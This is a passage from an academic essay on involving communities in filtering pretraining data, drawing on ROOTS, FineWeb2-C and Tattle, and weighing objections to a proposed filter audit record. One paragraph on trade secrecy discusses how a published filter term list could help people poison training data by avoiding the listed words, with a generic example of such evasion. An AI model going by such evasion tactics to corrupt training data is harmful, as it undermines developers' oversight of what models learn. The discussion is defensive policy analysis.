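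Shilton and Srinivasan also cite the Southeast Asian Archive at the University of California, Irvine, whose archivist consulted Vietnamese, Cambodian and Laotian residents about what to collect. They call it a success, but they do not compare the result with what the archivist would have chosen alone. They concede that participation takes a lot of time, that community members disagree, and that their own method is too labor-intensive for most archives. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary quotes that last admission in its entry for *participatory archives*.

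The ROOTS project is the closest trial in pretraining. It held events with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, where participants helped catalog 252 sources. Sources that participants selected supplied 62 percent of the final text. The rest came from a web crawl, and native speakers of 13 languages set its filters, using a tool that showed how changing a threshold would affect real documents. They also adapted the lists of flagged words to catch pornographic spam without removing ordinary writing about sex. Their settings removed 5.2 percent of the Basque documents and 48.8 percent of the Bengali ones. That difference probably comes partly from the pages and partly from the speakers' choices, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

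The project used no crawled text in a language unless someone supplied settings for it. This was cautious, but it made each language's share of the corpus depend partly on who had joined. Participation also did not make up for a shortage of text, and the African languages came to only 0.4 gigabytes of the 1.6-terabyte corpus. Most participants were researchers, so a Bengali speaker who set a threshold may have had little in common with the people who wrote the pages.

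Hugging Face's *FineWeb2-C* let anyone with an account do a narrower task, rating web pages in their own language for educational value. Hugging Face wanted human ratings because a language model's may be unreliable outside English. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb2-C Leaderboard*, 452 people have submitted 58,125 ratings in 122 languages, an average of fewer than 500 per language. The first release included only languages that had reached 1,000 ratings. Contributors could rate a page as uneducational, but the task gave them no way to object to the criterion itself, which somebody else had chosen. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) describes a similar limit in earlier work with queer communities, where the experts gave advice but had little influence over later decisions about data and design.

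Contributors had more influence at Tattle, an Indian organization that builds datasets for detecting online abuse. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes two of its projects, a list of more than 650 slurs and a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing chatbots. The contributors were journalists, social workers, activists and others who had encountered such abuse in their lives or work. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex workers, and suggested adding "profession" as a category. They also argued that the "sex-related crimes" category should focus on sexual violence. But when the researchers asked how Tattle should license and govern the datasets, most contributors thought the organizers should decide. One asked why online abuse was a problem worth solving, since some of the journalists had faced physical violence.

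Applying written criteria with care is slow. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, had seven paid experts turn a framework of Islamic ethics into training examples. The experts produced roughly 2,800 reference answers and 5,400 pairs of better and worse answers in about a year. In blind comparisons, assessors preferred the model trained on the reference answers in 51 percent of judgments and the original model in 14 percent. This was post-training, where a few thousand examples can matter. Nobody could review 46.5 million documents at that pace, so in pretraining the people consulted can only set criteria and check samples. Desai and colleagues similarly suggest that communities help define what counts as toxic or high-quality text and that developers then build a filter to match.

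Sencar and colleagues also say that their framework does not represent what Muslims in general believe. A selection record should likewise state whether the people consulted spoke as experts, for a group, or for themselves. Five novelists cannot speak for all fiction writers, but they could tell the developer that a story in which the robot lies and gets caught differs from one in which the lie succeeds. The developer could then test whether a model learns different things from the two.

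The developer should hold these discussions after the first audit, because someone writing a list of words about killer robots would not have thought to invite people who use robotic arms.

### Objections

The first objection is likely to be cost. Suppose two people read each sampled document, taking three minutes each at $50 an hour. The three samples contain 2,400 documents, so the audit takes 240 hours and costs $12,000. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000, so an academic team would have good reason to object, though a company that spends millions on a training run would not. Each additional group requires another sample of 400 documents, which adds about $2,000, and most pipelines have several filters. Cost remains a valid objection for small teams working alone, but teams could share audits of the filters they have in common, much as Jo and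 Gebru propose that institutions form consortia to share the cost of managing data.

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing most of the record, because a competitor learns little from knowing that a company removed stories about robots. The objection is stronger for the filter's measured effect, since the company may have paid for several large training runs to find out whether the filter works. The record could give the direction and rough size of the effect at first and the exact figures a year later. If the company won't disclose even the direction, outsiders cannot judge whether the filter's benefit justified removing the text.

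Publishing the term list would help people who want to poison the training data, because they could easily avoid its 685 terms. Withholding the list until training ends does not protect the next model if the developer reuses it. But secrecy does little for a list of words, because anyone could guess that "robot" and "kills" are on it and write about a murderous "caretaker" instead. Secrecy may do more for a classifier whose rules are hard to guess. In either case, the risk of poisoning justifies withholding the exact rules from the public, but the developer can still publish the purpose, the counts and the audit.

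Consulting communities can also mean asking people to work for nothing. Desai and colleagues warn that poorly planned participation adds to the burden on groups that are already marginalized. Tattle paid its contributors 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the going rate for data work in India. It also limited sessions on the Hindi prompts to 90 minutes a week and offered counseling. The project had 23 contributors and six workshops, so their total pay, including a bonus at the end, cannot have exceeded about $4,200. Tattle still concluded that funders would find its approach too expensive for larger datasets, though an AI company could easily afford it. Paying people leaves two problems. If every developer reviews its filters once a year, the same few disability groups will receive the same request from all of them. People who depend on the fee may also hesitate to tell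 a developer that its filter is a mistake. Developers could reduce the first problem by sharing what they learn from a consultation, but that would not solve the second.

The hardest objection to answer is that the record would change nothing. When the NeurIPS conference made its documentation rules stricter, the documentation did not visibly improve. A developer could write the whole record after training, consult people who already agree with it, and set the limit on mistakes at 50 percent. Readers would at least notice a limit of 50 percent, and a developer who publishes the first three fields before training cannot easily rewrite them afterward. But the FBI's inadequate schedules led to a new appraisal because judges could read the schedules and order the appraisal. The proposed record's reviewer is outside the team but still works for the company. Unless a law or a contract lets someone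 outside the company refuse approval, a developer can complete all ten fields, learn that the filter removes too much, and use it anyway.
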